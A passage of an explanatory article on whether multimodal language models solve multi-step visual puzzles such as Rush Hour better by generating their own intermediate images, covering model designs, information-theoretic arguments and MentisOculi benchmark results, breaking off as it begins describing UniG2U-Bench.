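# Does self-generated imagery help language models reason through multi-step visual problems?

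## What a visual thought is and how it is tested

Large language models work through problems by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text so far shapes what comes next. Many of these models also take images as input, and a growing number can generate them. A model that generates images can include a drawing, or an internal code that stands in for one, among the steps that lead to its answer. Researchers call such a step a visual thought. They have tested visual thoughts mostly on problems that people tend to solve by imagining or sketching, such as sliding blocks, folded paper and mazes, to see whether the model solves more of them than it would by reasoning in words.

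### One puzzle, four ways to work on it

*MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of multi-step visual puzzles, including a version of the toy game Rush Hour. One puzzle shows a square parking lot from above, ten units on a side. A red car, R, is near the top wall and faces it, and the exit is a gap in the bottom wall directly below R. Cars B and C are parked at an angle across the lane between R and the exit. Three other cars and a fixed block take up some of the remaining space. Each car can move only straight forward or backward, and once it starts it slides until it touches a wall, the block or another car. The task is to list the moves that bring R to the exit.

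B has to move forward to clear the lane, because car E is directly behind it. B slides right until it hits the fixed block. C then moves forward, sliding down to the bottom wall and out of the lane, and R reverses out through the gap. No shorter solution exists.

A model can work this out in text, writing that B and C block the lane, that B has room only in front, and so on, and ending with the list of moves. This is text-only reasoning, in which the model may have an input image but every intermediate step is text.

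The model can also mix text with pictures. After "B forward", it generates a new image of the lot with B in its new place, and does the same after each later move. This alternation is usually called interleaved generation, and Zeller and colleagues prompt for it by asking for one image after every move.

Models can also alternate text with latent visual tokens instead of pictures. A latent visual token is a continuous internal vector, a long list of numbers meant to carry visual content, which the model feeds back to itself. In Mirage, the system described in *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the model emits a special token when it switches to this mode. Its current hidden state, the vector it would normally use to pick the next word, then becomes the next input. This produces no word or image, so a person cannot check by eye whether B ended up in the right place.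 Zeller and colleagues trained a model in this way on their parking puzzles, with four such vectors.

The last possibility is a video model, which receives the starting picture and an instruction and generates a clip of the cars moving. The imagery is itself the answer, so it has to be translated before it can be scored. Zeller and colleagues wrote a program that follows each coloured car from frame to frame, turns the paths into a list of moves and runs the list in a simulator.

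A language model can also draw by writing code or calling a separate image generator. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) orders the field's methods from fixed external tools (a cropper, an object detector), to code that the model writes, to images that the model generates itself.

### How a model reads a picture and how it draws one

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and outputs only text. It first passes the parking lot image through a vision encoder, a network that cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small connector network then converts these vectors to the size the language model uses for words. The converted vectors, called image tokens, join the word tokens in a single sequence. The model can draw on them at any later point through attention, the operation a transformer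 uses to weigh the earlier parts of its context.

The model samples each new word *y*ₜ from a distribution p(*y*ₜ | *v*, *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *v* is the image tokens and *x* is the question tokens. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) starts from this set-up. It may cause a difficulty because the tokens *v* describe the lot before any car has moved. Once car B has moved forward, its new position is represented only in what the model has written about it and in whatever its internal activations retain.

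A unified multimodal model can read and generate images as well as text, so it can add new image tokens partway through an answer. There are two common ways to build one.

In the first, the model represents pictures as tokens, as it does text. *Emu3.5* (2025), a 34-billion-parameter model from the Chinese institute BAAI, has a vocabulary of 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 image tokens. Each image token stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 1,024 of them. The model learns to generate both text and images by predicting the next token, and a separate decoder turns the image tokens into pixels. The image tokens it generates are already in its context, in the same code that it uses for pictures it receives.

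The second design gives the model a diffusion or flow component, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an image. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) gives the mathematics in a compact form. During training, the model receives a blend of a real image *x* and noise *ε*,

z = t·x + (1 − t)·σ·ε,

where σ sets the strength of the noise and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network learns to predict the clean image, and hence the direction (x − z)/(1 − t) that leads from the blend towards it. To draw, the model starts at t = 0 and follows its own predicted direction in small steps until t = 1. All parts of the picture take shape together, whereas a next-token model fills them in one after another.

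BAGEL, an open model that many later experiments use, belongs to this second family. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe its two sets of transformer weights, one for text and images that the model reads, the other for images that it draws. Both sets attend to one shared sequence. Deng and colleagues rejected a design that needs less compute, in which the language model passes a short string of vectors to an external image generator, because those vectors would have to carry everything the model had worked out so far. A marker token in the text starts the drawing. Ko, Kim and Kang (2026) explain in *Oddin* that emitting the marker activates the generation branch in SenseNova-U1.5, the successor of SenseNova-U1. The model can return to text when the image is complete.

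The finished picture must then be put in a form the model can read. BAGEL discards the noisy versions and keeps the image in two encodings, the clean code from the drawing side and the output of the vision encoder that also handles ordinary input images. Text that follows can attend to both. *Shape of Thought* (2026), which fine-tunes BAGEL to assemble objects part by part, keeps its intermediate pictures in the same two encodings.

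Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentUM* that this detour can distort the content, because a model with separate codes for drawing and reading must decode its picture to pixels and encode it again, and each conversion can introduce errors. Their own model uses a single set of discrete codes for both, trained so that a language model answers questions about an image in the same way from the codes as from the original features. The model can therefore read what it has generated without converting it to pixels. The codes lose some fine visual detail, which may not matter for a simple maze, but in the parking lot a fraction of a unit can decide whether two cars touch. SenseNova-U1 takes the opposite approach and uses no pretrained encoders. A light layer turns each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into a token, and another predicts pixel patches directly.

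A self-made picture can fail in two ways, whatever the design. Zeller and colleagues call it a generation error when the model draws the wrong state, for instance with C missing or B in the wrong place. An interpretation error occurs when the picture is right but the model misreads it or does not use it.

### Why people expected it to work

The idea comes partly from human mental imagery. Psychologists have studied mental rotation and mental paper folding since the early 1970s, and *Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) cites that work as the reason for having a language model track a spatial problem in pictures. Yang and colleagues also draw on mental imagery, but they argue for using a few latent vectors instead of a full image, because people imagining whether two jigsaw pieces fit picture the edges rather than every detail.

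The other source is the success of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2022 researchers found that this greatly improved performance on arithmetic and symbolic problems, at first with worked examples in the prompt and soon with little more than an instruction to think step by step. Extending the method to drawing seemed natural. Su and colleagues argue that a model that encodes a picture once and then reasons only in words loses spatial information that is hard to put into words. In their geometry example, a model that draws an auxiliary line can read the new right angles off the figure, while a text-only model would have to derive them. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the model drawing the line in the right place.

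In one early method, Visualization-of-Thought, Wu and colleagues added the instruction "Visualize the state after each reasoning step" to the prompt, and GPT-4 responded with small grids of characters and emoji between its sentences. In *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick had a model write Python drawing code, ran the code and returned the resulting image to the model. *Imagine While Reasoning in Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, which fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter unified model to generate images itself between text steps, without running drawing code.

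### What gets compared with what

The simplest condition is the direct answer, in which the model gives its solution with no intermediate steps. Text-only reasoning adds written steps. In visual chain-of-thought, some of the steps are images that the model made or received. Wu and colleagues formalize the difference for a problem *x*, text steps *z* and visualizations *v* (theirs consist of characters, but the scheme is general). In text-only reasoning, the model samples step *z*ᵢ₊₁ from p(*z* | *x*, *z*₁ … *z*ᵢ). With visualizations, it first samples *v*ᵢ given everything so far, and then samples *z*ᵢ₊₁ from p(*z* | *x*, *z*₁ … *z*ᵢ, *v*₁ … *v*ᵢ). If the visualizations show the state of the problem correctly, the model has more information for the next step, but if they show it incorrectly, the error carries over into that step.

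Experimenters also vary the number of pictures the model generates. Jin and colleagues test two layouts on mazes. In one, the model alternates text with a predicted picture for each action. In the other, it generates a single visual plan before solving the maze. The second layout is an example of generate-then-answer, in which the model makes one helper image and then reasons in text with that image in view.

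An oracle image is a correct intermediate picture that the experimenter supplies in place of the model's own. MentisOculi can provide these because a program creates every puzzle, records a solution and renders the state after each step. For the parking lot, the model would receive a picture of the lot after B has moved, another after C has moved, and so on, and be told to use them. Oracle images remove image-generation errors from the experiment. If the model still fails, either its problem was not a lack of correct pictures or it could not use them.

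These comparisons are easier to interpret when the model stays the same. If a unified model that generates pictures loses to a text-only model from the same company, the pictures might have hurt, but the two models also had different training. Yang and colleagues contend that training one model for both reasoning and image synthesis often weakens its reasoning. A cleaner test runs the same weights with images on and off, as Ko and colleagues do with SenseNova-U1.5. For Gemini 2.5, Zeller and colleagues also use a single image-capable model, counting answers with generated pictures in one condition and answers without them in the other. Their Gemini 3 comparison uses two separately released models, so a gap between them is harder to attribute to the pictures.

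Fine-tuned models need a separate control because training on a puzzle teaches a model to solve it, with or without imagery. Zeller and colleagues therefore retrained their latent-token models on the same 1,000 examples with the latent tokens removed. In an equivalent control for prompting, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4 with their visualization prompt, with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and with a prompt that forbade visualization, since the model sometimes drew grids unasked. Conversely, a unified model told to draw may answer in text alone, so Zeller and colleagues repeated such queries, up to fifteen times for Emu3.5, and scored only the answers that contained images.

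The amount of computation matters for a similar reason. Three pictures at 1,024 tokens each come to more than 3,000 tokens, while a short written solution might need a few hundred. A model that does better with pictures might also have done better with the same number of extra words, or with several attempts at the answer. In the tests of Ko and colleagues, interleaved reasoning produced 7.9 images per problem on average, and when they replaced all but the final image with short latent blocks, the number of generated tokens fell by 84%. Zeller and colleagues found that one generated video cost $3.20 per puzzle, over 21 times the cost of Gemini 2.5 with pictures and over 60,000 times its cost without them. Token counts are also an incomplete measure, because Emu3.5 can generate the tokens of an image in parallel, about 20 times faster than one by one. Latent methods use more computation than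 their short outputs suggest. *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026), whose model loops hidden states back into itself, points out that output length leaves out this hidden computation, and that any claimed advantage over explicit reasoning needs to be tested under matched conditions.

The choice of problem matters as much as the controls. Many visual questions, such as how many cars are in the lot, can be answered from the input image alone, and a second picture would add little. In a multi-step problem, each move changes the state on which the next move depends. If R goes backward at the start, it slides less than one unit and stops against B. As the third move, the same command takes R out of the lot. A model that plans all three moves from the first picture has to keep track of the changes made by the first two, which no input image shows, and a visual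 thought would do this tracking for it.

Multi-step problems also differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. Li and colleagues give the model the moves and ask where they lead. In Zeller and colleagues' parking-lot puzzles, the model must also find the moves. They grade the puzzles by the minimum number of steps needed, from one to five. They set the cars at odd angles and off any grid, because a model can convert a grid into coordinates and solve the puzzle as text. Any sequence of moves that brings the red car to the exit in the simulator counts as correct.

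## Why drawing might help, and why it might not, in theory

Drawing the state of a puzzle gives a model an image to reason from, but the model can draw it wrong. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off mathematically. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who prompted GPT-4 to draw emoji grids.) The paper treats a puzzle as a small world with a true state, such as the exact positions of all the cars in the parking lot. A reasoner has only observations of this state, which can be photographs, diagrams or descriptions in words. A world model predicts observations that the reasoner has not received, such as how a stack of cubes looks from behind, or how the parking lot looks after car B has moved.

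### Reasoning errors and world-modelling errors

In this scheme, a chain of thought is a series of pairs, (r₁, o₁), (r₂, o₂), and so on. Each r is a reasoning step in text, such as a decision to move B forward, and each o is an observation of the resulting state. The observation can be a generated picture or a verbal description, such as a list of coordinates. If there is no observation, the model has to track the state in its internal activations. The question is r₀, the input image is o₀, and the final answer A is the last reasoning step.

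Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on the error in the final answer:

KL(p(A) ‖ pθ(A)) ≤ Σ E[KL(p(rᵢ | Rᵢ) ‖ pθ(rᵢ | Rᵢ))] + Σ E[KL(p(oᵢ | Rᵢ, rᵢ) ‖ pθ(oᵢ | Rᵢ, rᵢ))]

For a given question and input image, p is the distribution of ideal chains and answers, and pθ is the distribution that a model with weights θ produces. Rᵢ is everything in the chain before step i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. E is an average over ideal chains. The r terms sum to the reasoning error, and the o terms sum to the world-modelling error.

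The proof starts from the fact that a model can make a mistake in the middle of a chain and still reach the right answer, so the divergence between whole chains is at least as large as the divergence between answers. A standard rule then splits the divergence between chains into one term per step.

A model that draws nothing has no world-modelling error, but its text steps are harder, because it has to work out the current state as well as the next move. Each picture can add world-modelling error, so drawing lowers the upper bound on total error only if it reduces the error in the text steps by more than it adds. A lower bound of this kind does not guarantee a lower actual error. The formula also averages over ideal chains, so each term measures the error in the model's next step when all the earlier steps are correct. It does not account for how the model continues from its own wrong picture.

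### How much an observation can tell

Theorem 2 limits how much easier the text steps can get. Wu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a step by its entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about what an ideal chain does next. Having the observations o₁ … oᵢ₋₁ in view lowers this uncertainty by some amount, which is never negative, and

reduction ≤ min( MI(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁ ; s₁ … sᵢ₋₁), MI(rᵢ ; s₀ … sᵢ₋₁, r₀ … rᵢ₋₁) )

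where each s is the true state behind the observation with the same number. MI is mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that knowledge of another removes. The o-and-s term is how much the observations reveal about the states. The term that begins with rᵢ is how much the next step depends on the states and on the earlier steps. The smaller of the two sets the limit, because an observation can influence an ideal next step only through the state it shows.

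In the parking lot, there are six cars with two commands each, so a step that only names the next move conveys at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. One of Emu3.5's 1,024-token pictures can hold 17,408 bits, at 17 bits per token. Almost none of that capacity bears on the choice of move, but the model can make a mistake in any part of the picture. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that an observation should show what the next step needs, and that extra detail can do harm by raising the world-modelling error.

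For the parking lot, the true limit is even lower. A corollary covers problems in which observations show the whole state and every action has one definite result. The input image and the moves then determine every later state, so tracking the state explicitly reduces uncertainty by exactly zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that explicit tracking brings no benefit in such problems, given enough data and model capacity, and they connect this to mazes, where their fine-tuned model gained nothing from drawing. But the conditions also seem to hold for paper folding, since the input shows every fold and unfolding has only one outcome. The same model did gain from drawing there, and that gain cannot be explained by drawing supplying missing information.

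### The visual superiority hypothesis

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that, in tasks grounded in the physical world, a model that generates images of that world works with representations that are "more informative and knowledge-rich" than verbal ones. They call this the visual superiority hypothesis.

The claim that drawings are more informative than text assumes that some things are hard to put into words, such as the outline of a half-unfolded sheet, which a drawing shows directly. Theorem 2 holds for observations of any kind, so it does not by itself favour pictures. A complete list of coordinates would score as well as a perfect drawing. Pictures have an advantage only where the description is incomplete or ambiguous.

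The claim about knowledge has a theorem of its own. Suppose a model first trains on general data P and then on a sample from a task T, and fine-tuning can move its weights by a distance of at most ρ. With high probability, its error on the task exceeds the best possible error by no more than

2ε + L · max(0, √(4 · TV(P, T) / μ) − ρ)

ε is the error from learning from a limited sample, and it grows with the complexity of what the model has to learn. TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. L and μ describe how steeply the error changes as the weights move. The less the task resembles the general data, the further the best weights for the task may be from the pretrained ones, and a model that cannot reach them is left with some error as a result.

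Wu and colleagues point out that the internet has many visual demonstrations of paper folding but few detailed verbal descriptions of how folds behave, so a model should need less fine-tuning to predict folds in pictures than in words. This is plausible, but the bound does not establish it, because folding makes up a tiny share of any general text or image dataset, and the total variation distance is therefore close to 1 in both cases. Support for this part of the hypothesis has to come from fine-tuning experiments.

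A larger gap is that a real model can make interpretation errors when it reads the picture. The reduction in Theorem 2 holds for ideal chains, in which the next step uses everything relevant that the picture shows. Under Theorem 1, interpretation errors would count as reasoning errors, but neither theorem gives a reason to expect them to be small. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) treats every crossing between text and image as a place where information can be lost, and a chain with five pictures has ten crossings.

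Wu and colleagues also assume that all kinds of observation share one ideal line of reasoning. Under this assumption, a picture can make a step more certain but cannot prompt a different plan, which is one reason people sketch.

### The picture adds no new facts

The main argument against drawing is that a self-generated picture adds no information about the puzzle. The picture depends only on the question, the input image, the text so far, the model's weights and some random noise. The model had all of these before it started to draw, except the noise, which is unrelated to the puzzle. An oracle image, by contrast, adds information from the experimenter's simulator.

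Information theory has an exact form of this point, the data processing inequality. For any function t,

MI(t(X) ; Y) ≤ MI(X ; Y)

so no processing of X can make it reveal more about Y. Let X be the model's context and Y the correct answer. The picture t(X) then contains no fact about the answer that the context lacked.

The argument also limits what Theorem 2 can guarantee when part of the scene is hidden. In the theorem, observations come from the true state, so a view of the back of a cube stack can reduce uncertainty by revealing cubes that the input image does not show. A model that draws the back of the stack can only guess at those cubes, and its guess may make its next step more definite without making it more likely to be right.

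That leaves two ways a drawing could help. It could let the model use knowledge that it learned from images but doesn't use when reasoning in text, such as how a fold mirrors a hole. Using this knowledge doesn't necessarily require drawing when the model answers. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, for example, trains a model on reasoning chains that contain images, then has it reason in text alone. Drawing could also make the computation easier.

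Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain how processing can make computation easier without violating the data processing inequality. They define the usable information in X about Y as the amount by which X improves the best prediction of Y by a reader who can use only a certain family of prediction rules. This equals ordinary mutual information for a reader without limits, but processing can increase it for a limited one. Their example is an encrypted message and its plain text, which hold the same information for anyone with unlimited computing power. A program that handles ordinary language can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decryption creates usable information.

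A picture of the parking lot after two moves could do the same for a model that can read a position off an image but makes mistakes when it calculates one. So could a written list of the new coordinates. Drawing could still be useful despite the argument, but its advocates have to show that a particular model computes or reads the state more reliably in pictures than in words.

### The same information, unequal effort

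Larkin and Simon (1987) worked out this distinction for pencil-and-paper diagrams in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. According to Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, the idea grew out of a 1970s dispute among psychologists about whether the mind contains image-like representations.

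Larkin and Simon's simplest example has three pulleys, some ropes and two weights in balance, and asks for the ratio of the weights. The verbal and diagram versions take the same seven inferences and give the same answer, five to one. In the verbal version, the facts form a list, and the solver has to search it for the facts each inference needs, which by their count means examining 138 items. In the diagram, everything about a rope or pulley is in one place, next to the parts it touches, so the solver moves from each part to its neighbour and hardly has to search.

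Diagrams also show some things that words leave implicit. A line that crosses two parallel lines creates eight angles, which a problem statement may never mention but anyone who draws the figure sees. Larkin and Simon assume that people make such inferences by eye with essentially no effort.

Neither advantage necessarily carries over to a language model. A transformer's attention can weigh all the earlier tokens at once, so searching through sentences may be much easier for it than for a person. A vision encoder also processes images differently from a human eye, and Larkin and Simon argue that a diagram helps only those who have the procedures for using it. They suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may not know how to draw conclusions from them.

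A picture can be easier than text for people to use but harder for a given model. Zeller and colleagues wrote out their parking-lot puzzles as text, giving the size of the lot, the position of the exit, and the centre, dimensions, orientation and line of motion of every car. The text loses no information, but a person would find it far more laborious to use than the picture. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved the text version about as well as people do, but fell far behind people when they worked from the picture.

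### When pictures pay

Whether drawing helps on balance depends on how often the pictures are right and how much harm the wrong ones do. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of puzzles by text-only reasoning. When it draws and all its pictures are faithful, it solves 90%. When at least one picture is wrong, it solves 40%. If a share q of its chains are faithful, its accuracy with pictures is

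0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q

which reaches 0.7 at q = 0.6. Pictures pay only if at least 60% of the chains are faithful. In general, the break-even share is

q* = (text − wrong) / (faithful − wrong)

where the three words stand for the accuracies in the three conditions.

Setting accuracy lower with wrong pictures than with text is a substantive assumption. In Theorem 2, an observation can never increase uncertainty, and the definition from Xu and colleagues has the same property because it requires that the reader can always ignore X. But a model is not guaranteed to be able to ignore a wrong picture in its context. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* that plausible but incorrect pictures mislead models.

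Because q is the share of whole chains that are faithful, each picture must be right more often than q. If each picture is right with probability f, and errors are independent, a chain of n pictures is faithful with probability fⁿ. For 60% of chains to be faithful, f must be about 90% with five pictures and about 95% with ten. If f were 90% with ten pictures, only 35% of chains would be faithful, and the model would solve 57% of the puzzles, 13 percentage points less than without drawing.

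The break-even point moves a good deal when one of the accuracies changes. All the figures in this table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Case | Text | Faithful pictures | Wrong pictures | Faithful chains needed | Fidelity per image, 5 images | Fidelity per image, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Better text reasoning | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% | 96% | 98% |
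| Less harm from wrong pictures | 70% | 90% | 60% | 33% | 80% | 90% |
| Poorer use of faithful pictures | 70% | 75% | 40% | 86% | 97% | 98% |

The better a model reasons in text, the more reliable its drawings must be to help, so a drawing method that helps a weak model can hurt a stronger one. A model that can ignore a bad picture can make many more drawing errors and still benefit. If a model does no better with faithful pictures than with text, q* is 1 or more, and improving its drawing will not make pictures useful.

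*Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) reports that 75% of 120 audited images were faithful. At that rate, a single image would exceed the starting example's 60% threshold, but a chain of two would not, since 0.75² is about 56%.

The weak point of the calculation is that it assumes errors are independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if the error rate at each step, given that all earlier steps were correct, never exceeds ε, the chance that all n steps succeed is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, with equality when errors are independent. Errors in a real chain may not be independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model, not fitted to data, in which mistakes that stay in the context make later mistakes more likely. Errors would then cluster in the same chains, and more chains would be error-free than the average fidelity per image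 suggests. If instead the pictures get harder to draw as the puzzle goes on, fewer chains would be error-free than that average suggests.

One large set of measurements is close to what independent errors would produce. The system in *Imagine to Act* (2026) generates screenshots of a program's interface as it would look after each user action, and an automatic checker grades them. At every step from the first to the tenth, between 78% and 85% of the new screenshots passed. The share of chains with no failures fell from 84.6% after one step to 9.3% after ten. If errors were independent and occurred at those rates, the share after ten steps would be between 9% and 19%.

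The arithmetic favours drawing few pictures. Generate-then-answer draws a single helper image, so the starting example needs a fidelity of only 60%. But one image cannot show every state of a multi-step puzzle, so accuracy with a faithful picture may also be lower, which would raise the required fidelity.

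## Ready-made models with and without their own images

Running a model on the same puzzles with and without its own images shows whether drawing improves its accuracy. Zeller and colleagues have done this in the most detail for multi-step puzzles. In MentisOculi, they found no kind of self-generated imagery that reliably beat reasoning in text. Other teams report gains on puzzles that look similar, and much of the difference comes from what they compare the images with and how they count a correct answer.

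### Five puzzles that are hard to put into words

MentisOculi contains five kinds of puzzle. In Form Board, the model picks which of five pieces fill a target outline with no gaps or overlaps. In Hinge Folding, it gives the angle, in steps of 90 degrees, by which each hinge in a chain of rigid shapes must turn to fold the chain into a target shape. In Paper Fold, it sees how a square sheet is folded and where a hole is punched through the layers, then chooses the correct unfolded sheet from five options. Rush Hour is the parking-lot puzzle. In Sliding Puzzle, a photograph is cut into tiles, one is blanked out and the rest are scrambled, and the model lists the moves that restore the picture.

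Each task has 30 puzzles at each of the five difficulty levels, for 750 in all. With 30 puzzles, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Results at a single level can therefore show a large effect of drawing but not a gain of five or ten points, and patterns that hold across levels are more reliable.

Like the parking lot, most of the other tasks don't use grids, and their shapes and angles take many words to describe. Sliding Puzzle uses a grid, but each tile holds a fragment of a photograph, and the model has to see which fragments belong together. Zeller and colleagues also left out scenes that image generators could not reasonably draw, such as those with ambiguous depth or very fine detail.

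The test covered four models that write only text (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL) and three that can generate images (the image versions of the two Gemini models, and Emu3.5). Gemini 3 did best overall, followed by GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, and the image versions of Gemini often trailed their text counterparts. Accuracy fell at higher levels, and at Level 5 every model was at or below chance. Even at Level 1, the models other than Gemini 3 did not reliably beat chance, except on Form Board.

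For Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle, chance is the probability that six random moves reach the goal at some point along the way. In a one-move Rush Hour puzzle with six cars, this is roughly 40% if the other moves do not interfere. A model that proposes one wrong move and stops can easily score lower. Zeller and colleagues attribute the below-chance scores mainly to such early stopping.

The image models also did not always draw. Gemini 3's image version produced no usable image sequence on 27% of puzzles, even with up to nine attempts at each. On Level 1 of Hinge Folding it failed on 80%, which leaves six puzzles to score. Emu3.5 failed to draw on 29% of puzzles overall. Zeller and colleagues found that including the text-only answers hardly changed the results, but comparisons on Hinge Folding are still weak. Rush Hour does not have this problem, since both Gemini image models drew on every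 puzzle.

### Every form of imagery on the parking lot

Zeller and colleagues also used Rush Hour as the task for comparing all the forms of imagery, because they could turn each kind of output into a list of moves and simulate it.

Interleaved pictures did not improve results. Gemini 3's image version did no better than Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 did no better with pictures than without, and the text-only models often outperformed those that used pictures.

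The video models, Google's Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6, did not score above chance at any level, even though the scoring was lenient. The program that read their clips counted only each car's first move and the order of the moves. It ignored colour changes, small distortions and anything that happened after the red car got out, and rejected a clip only for large changes such as a new object in the lot. At the lower levels, Veo did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 with pictures.

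Mirage, which alternates text with latent visual tokens, beat the ready-made text-only models on Levels 2 and 3 and came close to human accuracy on Level 2. It only matched Gemini 3 at Level 4 and was near chance at Level 5. Unlike the ready-made models, however, Mirage had trained on 1,000 parking puzzles. The table compares Mirage and a second latent method, Latent Sketchpad, with their controls without latent tokens.

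| Level | Mirage, latent tokens | Mirage, text only | Latent Sketchpad, latent tokens | Latent Sketchpad, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Over all 150 test puzzles, Mirage solved 85 with latent tokens and 88 without them. The latent version was ahead by only one puzzle on Level 2 and two on Level 3. Latent Sketchpad solved 50 with latent tokens and 63 without, even though its control model had learned to go straight from the input image to the answer with no written steps. The latent versions had a second stage of training in which they saw correct images of the solution, so the comparison favoured them if anything. Mirage's lead over Gemini 3 on the middle levels therefore seems to come from practice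 on the puzzle rather than from the latent tokens.

### Why the pictures did not help

Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 succeeded on the text version of Rush Hour, so these two models can plan the moves when they know exactly where everything is. They have trouble getting the layout from an image and keeping it up to date.

Drawing might have helped with the second part. To find out why it did not, Zeller and colleagues replaced the models' own pictures with oracle images. The effect depended on the task:

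- On Form Board, both Gemini image models reached their highest accuracy, far above chance and above their text-only counterparts. Errors in their own pictures had been holding them back.
- On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, oracle images brought the image models only level with their text-only counterparts.
- On Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle, oracle images helped little, and accuracy still did not reliably reach chance.

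The Rush Hour result is the most surprising, because the supplied pictures show the whole solution. Each picture differs from the one before by the position of a single car, so the model only needs to name the car that moved and say whether it went forward or backward. The failure is therefore almost purely an interpretation error. Supplying the pictures one at a time did not help either, so the models' difficulty probably did not come from handling several images at once.

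GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL cannot generate images, but they gained significantly more from the oracle images than the models that can. Zeller and colleagues suggest giving unified models the text-only models' ability to interpret images. Some of the gain may come from knowing how many steps the solution has, which the supplied sequence also reveals.

A further experiment tested whether a model's written answer follows from its own pictures. Zeller and colleagues adapted their video-reading program to extract moves from the image sequences of the three unified models, which gave each Rush Hour puzzle one answer from the text and one from the pictures. If the model drew each move faithfully and read its drawings correctly, the two answers would agree. Even at Level 1, about half of the puzzles that a model solved by text, pictures or both were solved by only one of them, and the moves from the pictures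 often reached the exit when those from the text did not. From Level 2 upward, the text was right far more often than the pictures.

Gemini 3's image version was nearly twice as accurate in text as Gemini 2.5's, but it had a larger share of puzzles on which only the text answer or only the image answer was right. The extra puzzles it solved in text were not the ones its images came closest to solving.

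The models' images got worse as the solutions got longer. On easy parking puzzles, Gemini 3's images often followed the true positions closely, with one new image for each move. On harder ones, it added exits, moved cars in directions they could not go, and made cars appear or vanish. These mistakes carried over into later images. Gemini 2.5 made such errors on all five tasks. Emu3.5 produced images that resembled the starting picture but did not follow the rules.

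### Longer reasoning, human solvers and cost

Methods that usually improve reasoning in text did not close the gap. GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens on average at its high reasoning setting as at its low one, with about the same accuracy. Worked examples in the prompt gave no consistent gain beyond Level 1, and examples with pictures of each step did no better than examples without. An automated search through 57 versions of the prompt found none better than the original. When the models could run Python code, they mostly used it to crop and resize the input image. The prompt search and the code experiment both used a low reasoning setting, so more reasoning combined with tools might still do better.

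The human data come from five doctoral students, two of whom were lead authors of the study. They had up to 30 seconds per parking puzzle and were told to answer as fast as they could. All five performed similarly, and they still solved more than 60% of the Level 5 puzzles. Zeller and colleagues then simulated shorter time limits by counting only the correct answers that arrived before a cut-off. Gemini 3's performance fell between that of people with five seconds and people with ten. The group is too small and selected to represent people in general, but the purpose was to find out how well a good human solver does.

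People also took longer over harder puzzles, whereas Gemini 3 used no more tokens at Level 5 than at Level 3. With oracle images, the token use of Gemini 2.5's image version did rise, almost exactly in line with the time people needed (linear fit, R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). Gemini 3's R² was only 0.68, but it was still the more accurate of the two on the hardest puzzles, so a model whose token use follows human solving time more closely is not necessarily better at solving the puzzles.

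Drawing also cost far more than working in text. At the prices Zeller and colleagues report, all 150 Rush Hour puzzles cost $480 with Veo 3.1, about $23 (15 cents each) with Gemini 2.5 generating images, and less than one cent with Gemini 2.5 in text. The three methods had roughly similar accuracy.

The newest of these models are from late 2025, and the results apply to that generation. The puzzle generators can make harder levels as models improve.

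### UniG2U-Bench and what it counts as a gain

In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of models and questions. Their benchmark has about 3,000 questions in seven categories, including geometry, charts, mazes and visual illusions. They ran 35 models: 21 openly available unified models, 11 that could read images but not generate them, and three that combined a language model with a separate image generator.

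They pair each unified model with a base model, an image-reading model that it was built on or, where none exists, the closest available one. The unified model answers in two modes, direct and generate-then-answer. For mazes and other multi-step puzzles, the second mode becomes interleaved generation, with a new image at each step. The gains are then differences in accuracy:

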